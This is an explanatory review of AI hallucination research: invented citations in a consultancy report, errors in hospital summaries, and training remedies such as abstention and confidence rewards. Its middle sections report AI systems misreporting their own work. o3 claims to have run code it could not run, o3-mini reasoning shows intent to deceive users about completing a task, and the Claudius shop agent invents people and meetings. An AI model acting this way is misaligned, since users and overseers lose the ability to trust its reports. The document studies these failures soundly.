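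Experts on AI make the same mistake. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) mentions a book about AI and truth that contained several made-up or misattributed quotations. It also cites a March 2026 paper that found service workers fail to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody is paying attention to the errors.

### Real sources with invented contents

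The newest models seldom invented references when Queen and Zou retested them, but Fan and colleagues found that models often cite a real source for something it does not contain. *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, a report published by the consultancy KPMG in October 2025, has the same problem. It described how companies around the world were using AI agents. In GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, investigators judged only five of the report's 45 citations accurate. Another 28 pointed to real sources but had altered titles or other false details, and 12 were too vague to match with any source.

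The investigators then compared the report's claims with the 33 sources they could identify. According to their table, 12 sources supported the claim, seven partly supported it and 14 did not. For example, the report cited a 2019 press release as evidence that a Japanese railway used AI agents, but the release does not mention AI. In another source, about a Dutch telecommunications company, the "agents" were human employees.

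GPTZero sells the software that flagged these citations, so it has an interest in finding errors. But according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*, the Financial Times confirmed the problems, and UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed what KPMG's report said about them. KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026 (Business Today, 2026).

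GPTZero suspects that somebody asked an AI research tool for examples of companies using agents and the tool exaggerated its findings to satisfy the request. This explanation would fit the "over-compliance" that Gao and colleagues linked to particular neurons, but GPTZero inferred it from the finished report without seeing the prompts.

Errors of this kind can spread. GPTZero found that ChatGPT and Gemini had begun to cite the KPMG report in their own answers. If a chatbot accurately repeats one of the report's false claims, a test that only checks whether the cited page supports the claim would mark the answer as correct.

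### Summaries of patients' records

Hospitals can compare a model's text with the record it is supposed to summarise. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a study by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues of a summarising tool built into the patient records of seven hospitals. The tool produced 706 summaries of 445 patient encounters, and the researchers built an automated detector that split each summary into small factual claims and checked them for hallucinations. They developed the detector on 30 summaries, compared it with physicians' judgments on another five, and ran it on the remaining 671. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims.

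The figure is therefore a share of claims, and the average summary had about 60 claims, of which the detector flagged seven. The figure is not accurate to two decimal places, because the detector disagreed with the physicians on about 3% of the 295 claims in the comparison, or nine claims. The true rate would be nearer 9% if all such disagreements were false alarms, and nearer 15% if all were missed hallucinations. Five summaries are too few to show how well the detector works on unusual patients.

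On average, the tool used 5.8% of the notes available for a patient. Its summaries could not include facts that appeared only in the unused notes, but hospital notes often repeat one another, so the share of relevant facts left out may have been lower than 94%. When the researchers had the tool summarise the same material again, only 37.9% of 385 pairs of summaries had the same meaning. The differences may not be fabrications, since two accurate summaries can select different facts.

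Other studies report much lower rates of invention, largely because they count different things. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a laboratory evaluation by Asgari and colleagues, who found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences and omissions in 3.45%. At that rate, if errors were independent, a note of 20 sentences would have about a 26% chance of containing at least one hallucination. According to epocrates, physicians in a Stanford pilot gave detailed feedback on 100 hospital discharge summaries and reported missing information in 25%, factual mistakes in 20% and made-up content in only 2%.

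*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* similarly found that physicians complained more often about missing or confusing information than about hallucinations. But one hallucination described a patient's "moderate" heart valve narrowing as "severe", which could lead to the wrong treatment.

The definition of hallucination also varies. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, reviewers applied the word to inferences that they did not consider wrong. For example, a model inferred from a patient's confusion and history of liver disease that the patient had a brain disorder caused by liver failure, which neither physician had said. The inference was reasonable, but the model failed to separate it from what the physicians had told each other. The same study found a more dangerous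 error. Several times, a physician said that a drug was under consideration or ready to give, and the summary stated that the patient had received it. These summaries presented a possibility as a fact, although the transcript contained the information needed to avoid the mistake.

Physicians' reports probably undercount such errors, because people are less likely to check polished text. Junior doctors at NYU Langone Health edited a smaller share of AI-written summaries than of physician-written ones, but senior doctors who reviewed the summaries found more inaccuracies in the AI-written drafts. A low rate of editing is therefore poor evidence of accuracy. *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, links concern about this result to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output and overlook its mistakes.

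### Answers about missing images

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported an experiment with CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. The researchers deleted all the images and kept the questions. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

o3 only had to detect that no image had been supplied. More knowledge of the world would not have helped, because the answer was in the missing image. The question may have misled it, since people who ask about a chart usually have one in front of them. OpenAI's explanation is that reasoning models may learn to lie about completing a task, or to be overconfident, because training rewards them for it. The large improvement in GPT-5 suggests that training has a strong effect on this failure. Like the hallucination rate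 on AA-Omniscience, though, the figure is useful only alongside a second measure, in this case how well the model answers when the image is present.

This was a controlled test, but OpenAI has also measured errors on prompts that represent ordinary ChatGPT traffic, with web browsing switched on. Unlike a collection of incidents, such a sample includes the correct answers. A chart from OpenAI gives these results:

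| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, without extended reasoning | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-5, with extended reasoning | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

With extended reasoning, GPT-5 made major errors in less than a quarter as many responses as o3 while making almost as many correct claims, so most of the improvement did not come from saying less. Both models are now more than a year old, and the error figures include misreadings and outdated facts as well as inventions.

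### Work that the model did not do

A model can also be wrong about its own actions. In April 2025 the nonprofit research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. The version of o3 that Transluce tested had no tool for running code, but often claimed to have run some. When a user asked for a large prime number, the model supplied one and described tests it claimed to have run to confirm it. The number was not prime, and when the user pointed this out, the model blamed a copying error. In another conversation it claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT.

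One of Transluce's hypotheses is that the model made false claims about its actions because it lacked access to its earlier reasoning, which OpenAI's software removed from the transcript after each turn. When a user later asked how it had reached an answer, the model had no record of its reasoning and had to infer what it had probably done. Programmers who post a program's output have normally run the program, so a model that applied the same assumption to its own message would infer that it had run the program too. This is the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, applied to actions. The hypothesis cannot account for false claims in a first reply, before any reasoning has been removed.

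Some false claims of this kind are closer to lies. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, to carry out an algorithm exactly as written and give the result. They report that on difficult requests like this, the model's reasoning often shows that it intends to deceive the user about having done the work. In those cases, the model has kept track of what it did and misreports it. The user sees the same sentence whether the model is confused or deceptive, so a record of false claims does not show how many came from confusion.

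The opposite mistake is to supply somebody else's part of a conversation. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* tested OpenManus, an agent, on simulated medical consultations. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, often with tools. OpenManus was supposed to learn about each case from a simulated patient and from test results, but in 97% of the scenarios it made up patient statements or measurements, 728 in total. A second model blocked 532 of them. The remaining 196 affected the diagnosis in 70% of scenarios.

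The agent wrote the patient's lines and then reasoned from them as though the patient had said them, so its failure to tell self from other led directly to false beliefs about the patient. A real clinic might give an agent fewer chances to do this, so the percentages apply only to the simulation.

### The shopkeeper in a blazer

*Project Vend* (June 2025), a report by Anthropic, describes a model that was mistaken about itself. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model, nicknamed Claudius, looked for suppliers, set prices and exchanged messages with customers. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

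On 31 March Claudius described a conversation with Sarah from Andon Labs about restocking, but nobody called Sarah worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It later claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees told it that a language model could not do that, it responded with alarm and tried to email Anthropic's security staff.

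Of the cases in actual use, Claudius's conversation with Sarah is the closest to the invitation example, in which an assistant invents a date and credits it to the user. Claudius attributed its own invention to another person and defended it when someone who knew better corrected it, so the correction at first made matters worse. The contract signing is a failure to separate fiction from fact, since the address comes from a television programme.

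The blazer may have a similar origin to o3's MacBook. Nearly everyone who has written messages about running a shop had a body and clothes, so a model that inferred its own nature from its messages could easily conclude that it had them too. Anthropic did not know what caused the episode, but noted that the setup had misled Claudius by presenting Slack, a messaging service, as email. A single episode cannot show how often agents become confused in this way.

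Claudius stopped claiming to be a person after it noticed that the date was 1 April. Its notes then described a meeting in which Anthropic's security staff explained that somebody had altered it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. The meeting never took place, so Claudius's reason for stopping was another invention, which it attributed to the staff.

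## Trials of training and other methods to reduce hallucination

Teaching a model the facts it lacks is one way to try to stop it from inventing answers, but Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that this can make it hallucinate more.

### New facts and lost facts

The researchers first tested which factual questions PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, could already answer. They asked it each question in ten prompts with different worked examples and collected 17 answers per prompt. If all 170 were wrong, they called the fact unknown. For example, when asked where Benedict is, the model named Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas but never the reference answer, Hubbard County. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on question-and-answer sets of equal size but with different proportions of unknown facts.

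The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned them it got worse at other questions. The relation was close to a straight line:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Accuracy is in percent, and k and u are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. If half the training examples are known and half are unknown, the model should score about 40.6% when it has learned only the known half, and 36.4% when it has learned both halves.

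The damage was greatest when the researchers trained the model on unknown facts alone until it had memorised them. It then correctly answered only 56% of the test questions it had reliably got right before. Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, because the model learned the known examples first, and removing the unknown examples worked about as well. But neither method teaches the model many new facts.

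There are three main explanations for the damage. Training on unfamiliar facts may teach a model the habit of answering without a basis, use up limited storage, or interfere with similar facts already stored. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) tested these explanations by teaching a model invented facts about two kinds of name. After learning, for example, that a place called "Bergadena" is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning the same kind of facts about codes such as "Loc_fcfb42" caused almost no mistakes, even with a million of them. A habit of guessing or a shortage of storage should have done similar harm in both cases, so interference is the best explanation.

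That conclusion covers only facts the model used to know, because Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model previously got right. The habit of guessing may still explain why models make up answers about things they never knew. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites an earlier finding that fine-tuned models answer unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers paired with unfamiliar examples in training.

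Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation to reduce the interference between new and old facts. They trained the model briefly on known facts, froze a copy, and then penalised the model for departing from the copy's predictions while it learned new facts. Accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 percentage points instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as it did without the penalty. When they instead updated only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, the model kept its old facts but learned just 1% of the new ones.

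They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 ordinary instructions, a more realistic test. Its accuracy on facts it had already learned was 82.0% before this training, 79.5% after standard training and 85.2% with self-distillation. Judges slightly preferred the self-distilled model's replies, so the method had no visible drawback here. The method preserves knowledge but doesn't help a model detect gaps in it.

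### Training a model to abstain

R-Tuning, a method from 2024, bases its training data on which questions a model already answers correctly. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes one implementation. The trainers ask the model each question, then write a target reply that gives the reference answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. Because the target always includes the reference answer, this also trains the model on facts it didn't know, which Gekhman and colleagues warned against.

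In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a version without this problem. They sampled 256 answers to each question and, if none was right, made "I don't know" the target reply.

They compared it with reinforcement learning, in which a model answers a question several times and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Under a two-way reward, a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores −1. An invented date and "I don't know" then score the same, so training favours neither. Under a three-way reward, abstaining scores 0, between a wrong answer and a right one.

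The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions for Llama 3.1 8B. "Wrong" is a share of all questions, unlike the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, with documents | Wrong, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 41.1% | 58.9% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 40.1% | 48.8% |
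| Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% |

Without documents, R-Tuning and the three-way reward made the model abstain about equally often, but the three-way reward preserved far more correct answers. When the model answered, it was correct 60% of the time after training with the three-way reward and 37% after R-Tuning. Fine-tuning itself probably caused some of R-Tuning's drop in correct answers, since ordinary fine-tuning also reduced them.

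Llama trained with the three-way reward gave only about one fewer right answer per hundred questions than the untrained model. Compared with the two-way reward, which a developer who cared only about accuracy would use, it lost 5.7 of 36.7 right answers per hundred questions, or about a sixth, but wrong answers fell by two thirds. The same comparison was less favourable for Qwen2.5-7B, which lost about a third of its right answers.

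*TIAR* (2026) points out that the three-way reward sets a fixed threshold for answering. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of 2p − 1, and abstaining earns 0, so answering is better only when p is above 50%. *TIAR* proposes an abstention reward that varies with the question, from 1 if all the model's attempts fail to −1 if they all succeed. But at a success rate of 50%, answering and abstaining both still have an expected reward of 0, so the threshold stays the same. The change strengthens the training signal on very easy and very hard questions, which may help a model learn, but a medical service that wanted answers only when they were more than 90% likely to be right would still need a larger penalty for errors.

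A large penalty can make a model stop answering altogether. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school mathematics problems, which it initially got right 70.1% of the time. With a penalty of λ for an error, its average answer started with an expected reward of

0.701 − 0.299λ

which is zero when λ is 2.34. When the researchers set the penalty at four times that value, the model ended up abstaining on at least 99% of problems in both training runs. It even declined every problem that it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

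Declining those problems lowered the model's expected reward, because at that penalty answering scores better on average than declining whenever the chance of being right is above about 90%. Training probably made the model less likely to answer any problem before it learned which ones it could solve. At the start, its average answer scored about −2.1 and "I don't know" scored 0. Within 80 training steps the model had almost stopped giving answers, which left few to reward. The penalty formula that Kalai and colleagues proposed sets the right incentive, but a developer may have to raise the penalty gradually for a model to learn from it.

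Smaller rewards for abstaining appear safer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards can substantially reduce wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Abstention reduces many degrees of confidence to a choice between answering and declining. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead trained a model to state how confident it was in each answer. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

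R = c − (q − c)²

Suppose that an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model claims to be 100% confident, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, an average of 0.2. If it states 60%, it earns 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, an average of 0.36. In general, the expected reward for an answer with probability p is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The expected reward is highest when q equals p, where it equals p². The reward therefore favours honest confidence and, because p² grows with p, the answer most likely to be right.

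Other measures of confidence error can fail this second test. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, on average if the model gave its confidence as 50%. An answer that was certain to be wrong would score 0 if the model gave its confidence as 0%. On hard questions, a model would therefore score best by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence.

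Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining information from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. Calibration error is the average gap, across ten bands of confidence, between the model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that were right.

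| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with confidence from a probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

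The new reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. But a model that always stated a confidence of 62% would also have almost no calibration error. Its average squared error would be about 0.24, compared with 0.21 for the trained model, so the improvement over this uninformative strategy was small. The AUROC of 0.69 supports the same reading, as it is just below the range that Yona and colleagues found for factual questions.

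The AUROC hardly changed on the other datasets, so the model could still rank answers from doubtful to reliable. Calibration got worse, meaning that the model's confidence matched its accuracy less well. A developer who moves such a model to a new subject could therefore correct its confidence with a modest number of graded answers from that subject.

Damani and colleagues also tried briefly fine-tuning the model on examples of reasoning about uncertainty before training it on mathematics. This gave the best calibration, but accuracy on other subjects fell considerably. They suspect that the fine-tuning caused forgetting. That would fit the damage Gekhman and colleagues observed, though the fine-tuning here taught a style of analysis rather than new facts.

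When a model states its confidence, users can choose their own threshold afterwards, so a hospital and a quiz app could use the same model with different thresholds. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) converts stated confidence into abstention by withholding any answer whose confidence is below λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the penalty for an error.

A developer might also take the reward directly from a probe of the network's internal state. But the linear probe in the table, which the researchers fitted after training and did not use as a reward, was fairly well calibrated on HotpotQA and almost useless on other subjects. A model rewarded by such a probe could learn to score well in ways that had little to do with truth. Orgad and colleagues' finding that probes capture several task-specific signals suggests the same problem.

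### Documents and web search

Retrieval puts relevant documents into the prompt, so a model can read an answer instead of recalling it. In OpenAI's tests on biographies scored with FActScore, web access reduced the error rate of GPT-5 with extended reasoning from 3.7% to 1.0%, and that of o3 from 24.2% to 5.7%. On HalluHard's harder questions, web search helped, but the cited sources still didn't support many claims.

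In Wei and colleagues' experiments, retrieved documents alone did little for Llama 3.1 8B. With a prompt but no training, the documents raised its right answers from 32.1% to 37.7%, but its wrong answers also rose slightly, from 53.1% to 54.1%, as its abstentions fell from about 15% to 8%. After training with the three-way reward, documents raised right answers by 13 points and wrong answers fell a little. Retrieval and abstention training seem to complement each other, since retrieval supplies information and the training affects what a model does when that information is inadequate.

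Retrieval also tests a model's faithfulness to documents instead of its recall. A model with documents has two sources of information, its memory and the documents, and they can disagree. It should usually follow a recent document over an outdated memory, but it should sometimes rely on its memory over a document that is wrong, such as KPMG's report on AI agents. Either way, it has to track which source each claim came from.

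Suppose a user uploads a film review that doesn't name the director, then asks who directed the film. The model writes, "According to the review, the director is…" and gives a name it learned in training. Even if the name is right, the model has attributed it to the wrong source. Giving a model documents is a way to reduce factual errors, but it also makes this kind of source confusion possible.

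The rewards in these experiments don't discourage models from attributing to a document something it doesn't say. When Damani and colleagues removed both relevant paragraphs, a model that remembered the answer still earned full marks for correctness, whether it treated the answer as something it had read or something it had recalled. Training of this kind could improve factuality without making this error less likely.

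### Reasoning and second attempts

Reasoning before answering has a mixed record. PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's hallucination problem is getting worse according to OpenAI's own tests* relays SimpleQA figures from the *New York Times*. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 hallucinated on 44% of questions, and its successors o3 and o4-mini on 51% and 79%. The later GPT-5, however, made fewer than half as many incorrect claims with extended reasoning as without it in OpenAI's sample of ordinary ChatGPT traffic.

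The rewards used in training probably explain more of this than the reasoning itself does. After training with a reward for correctness alone, Llama 3.1 8B stopped abstaining and gave more wrong answers than before, and Qwen2.5-7B became more overconfident outside HotpotQA. Those were small models, and OpenAI has not published the rewards used to train o3 or GPT-5, so this explanation remains an inference. Reasoning also helps most when the answer can be worked out, such as whether 9,677 is prime, and it cannot supply a fact the model never learned, such as a person's birthday.

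Another option is to ask the model the same question several times and take the most common answer. Wei and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B before any further training. As they increased the number of answers, the model made fewer errors, gave more correct answers and abstained more often. After ordinary fine-tuning or training with a correctness-only reward, the model almost never abstained, and voting did little to reduce its errors. Training for accuracy had thus removed some of the disagreement and hesitation that voting could have used. But after training with Damani and colleagues' reward, weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence improved the results.

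Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. Kalai and colleagues' two-answer safeguard takes less computation but lowered accuracy under ordinary grading. Like semantic entropy, repetition does not detect an error that a model makes every time.

### A large reported improvement

Developers combine many changes in one release, so it is hard to attribute an improvement to any single method. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* describes the inexpensive model as "a significant step up on factuality and coding". Crónica Viva's *OpenAI presenta GPT-6.1 Terra, con mejor comprensión visual y menos errores factuales* (2026) reports the announcement's error rates of 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 16.7% for GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI measured on an internal benchmark with low reasoning effort.

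A fall of 37 percentage points is very large, and equal reasoning effort makes the comparison fairer. But we can't tell from the two numbers how much of the fall came from better knowledge and how much from more frequent abstention or shorter answers. An error rate above 50% also suggests that the questions were hard, so neither figure measures the error rate in ordinary use.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (2026) describes a deliberately hard test of factuality, which used ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for errors. Selecting conversations this way favours newer models. Suppose an old model makes an error in 20% of conversations and users flag all of them. Its error rate on the flagged conversations is 100%. A successor that also errs in 20% of conversations, but whose errors are unrelated to the old model's, would have an error rate of only 20% on the same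 collection, even though it is no more reliable.

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model of the same generation as Terra, are consistent with this. It was much less likely than GPT-5.5 to repeat the errors that users had flagged, but it made only slightly fewer factual errors overall. If the Terra figures come from a similar collection, part of Terra's improvement could have the same explanation.

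Company figures can also change after publication. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that the model's reported hallucination rate had fallen from 4.2% to 2% within hours, while the rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol had fallen from 12.2% to 9.4%. Sol's rate therefore went from about three times Astra's to nearly five times. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the available models' performance.

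### What the remedies change

The remedies act on different causes of hallucination:

| Remedy | What it mainly changes | Distinction it could improve |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering new facts, self-distillation | How much existing knowledge survives training | Neither |
| Rewards for abstaining | Willingness to answer when the chance of being right is low | Fact and fantasy |
| Rewards for accurate confidence | Use of internal signs of uncertainty | Fact and fantasy |
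| Retrieval and web search | Information available to the model | Neither |
| Reasoning and repeated answers | Use of knowledge the model already has | Fact and fantasy, in part |
| Training on a model's own actions or planted mistakes | How a model treats its earlier words | Self and other |

Rewarding a model for abstaining may improve its ability to tell its knowledge from its guesses, or only its use of an ability it already had. Wei and colleagues favour the first explanation, describing their model as better at recognising the limits of its knowledge, but their results fit the second equally well. Ferrando and colleagues showed that a base model already distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and the three-way reward could just strengthen the link between such signals and the answer "I don't know". Researchers could test this by fitting a probe for correctness to the network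 before and after training. If the probe worked equally well both times, the reward would have changed only how the model used the information.

Some remedies carry over to new subjects better than others. Damani and colleagues' model could rank its answers almost as well on other datasets as on HotpotQA, but the gains from Nam and colleagues' training against planted mistakes did not carry over reliably. Harm can carry over too. Gekhman and colleagues found that learning unknown facts also reduced accuracy on kinds of question absent from the training data, at a little over a third of the rate for the kinds that were present.

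The last row of the table has received much less testing than the others, and Ortega and colleagues' counterfactual teaching requires an available expert. A more practical method might reward correct attribution. After a long conversation, a grader could ask the model who first mentioned each date or name, then check the reply against the transcript. This would take little work because the transcript contains the answer, and nobody would have to establish whether the date itself was right.

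Such training would also test the idea, drawn from Piaget, that the two distinctions have a common origin. After training a model only on who said what, researchers could ask it for birthdays it never learned and see whether it abstained more often than before, while still answering the questions it had been able to answer.
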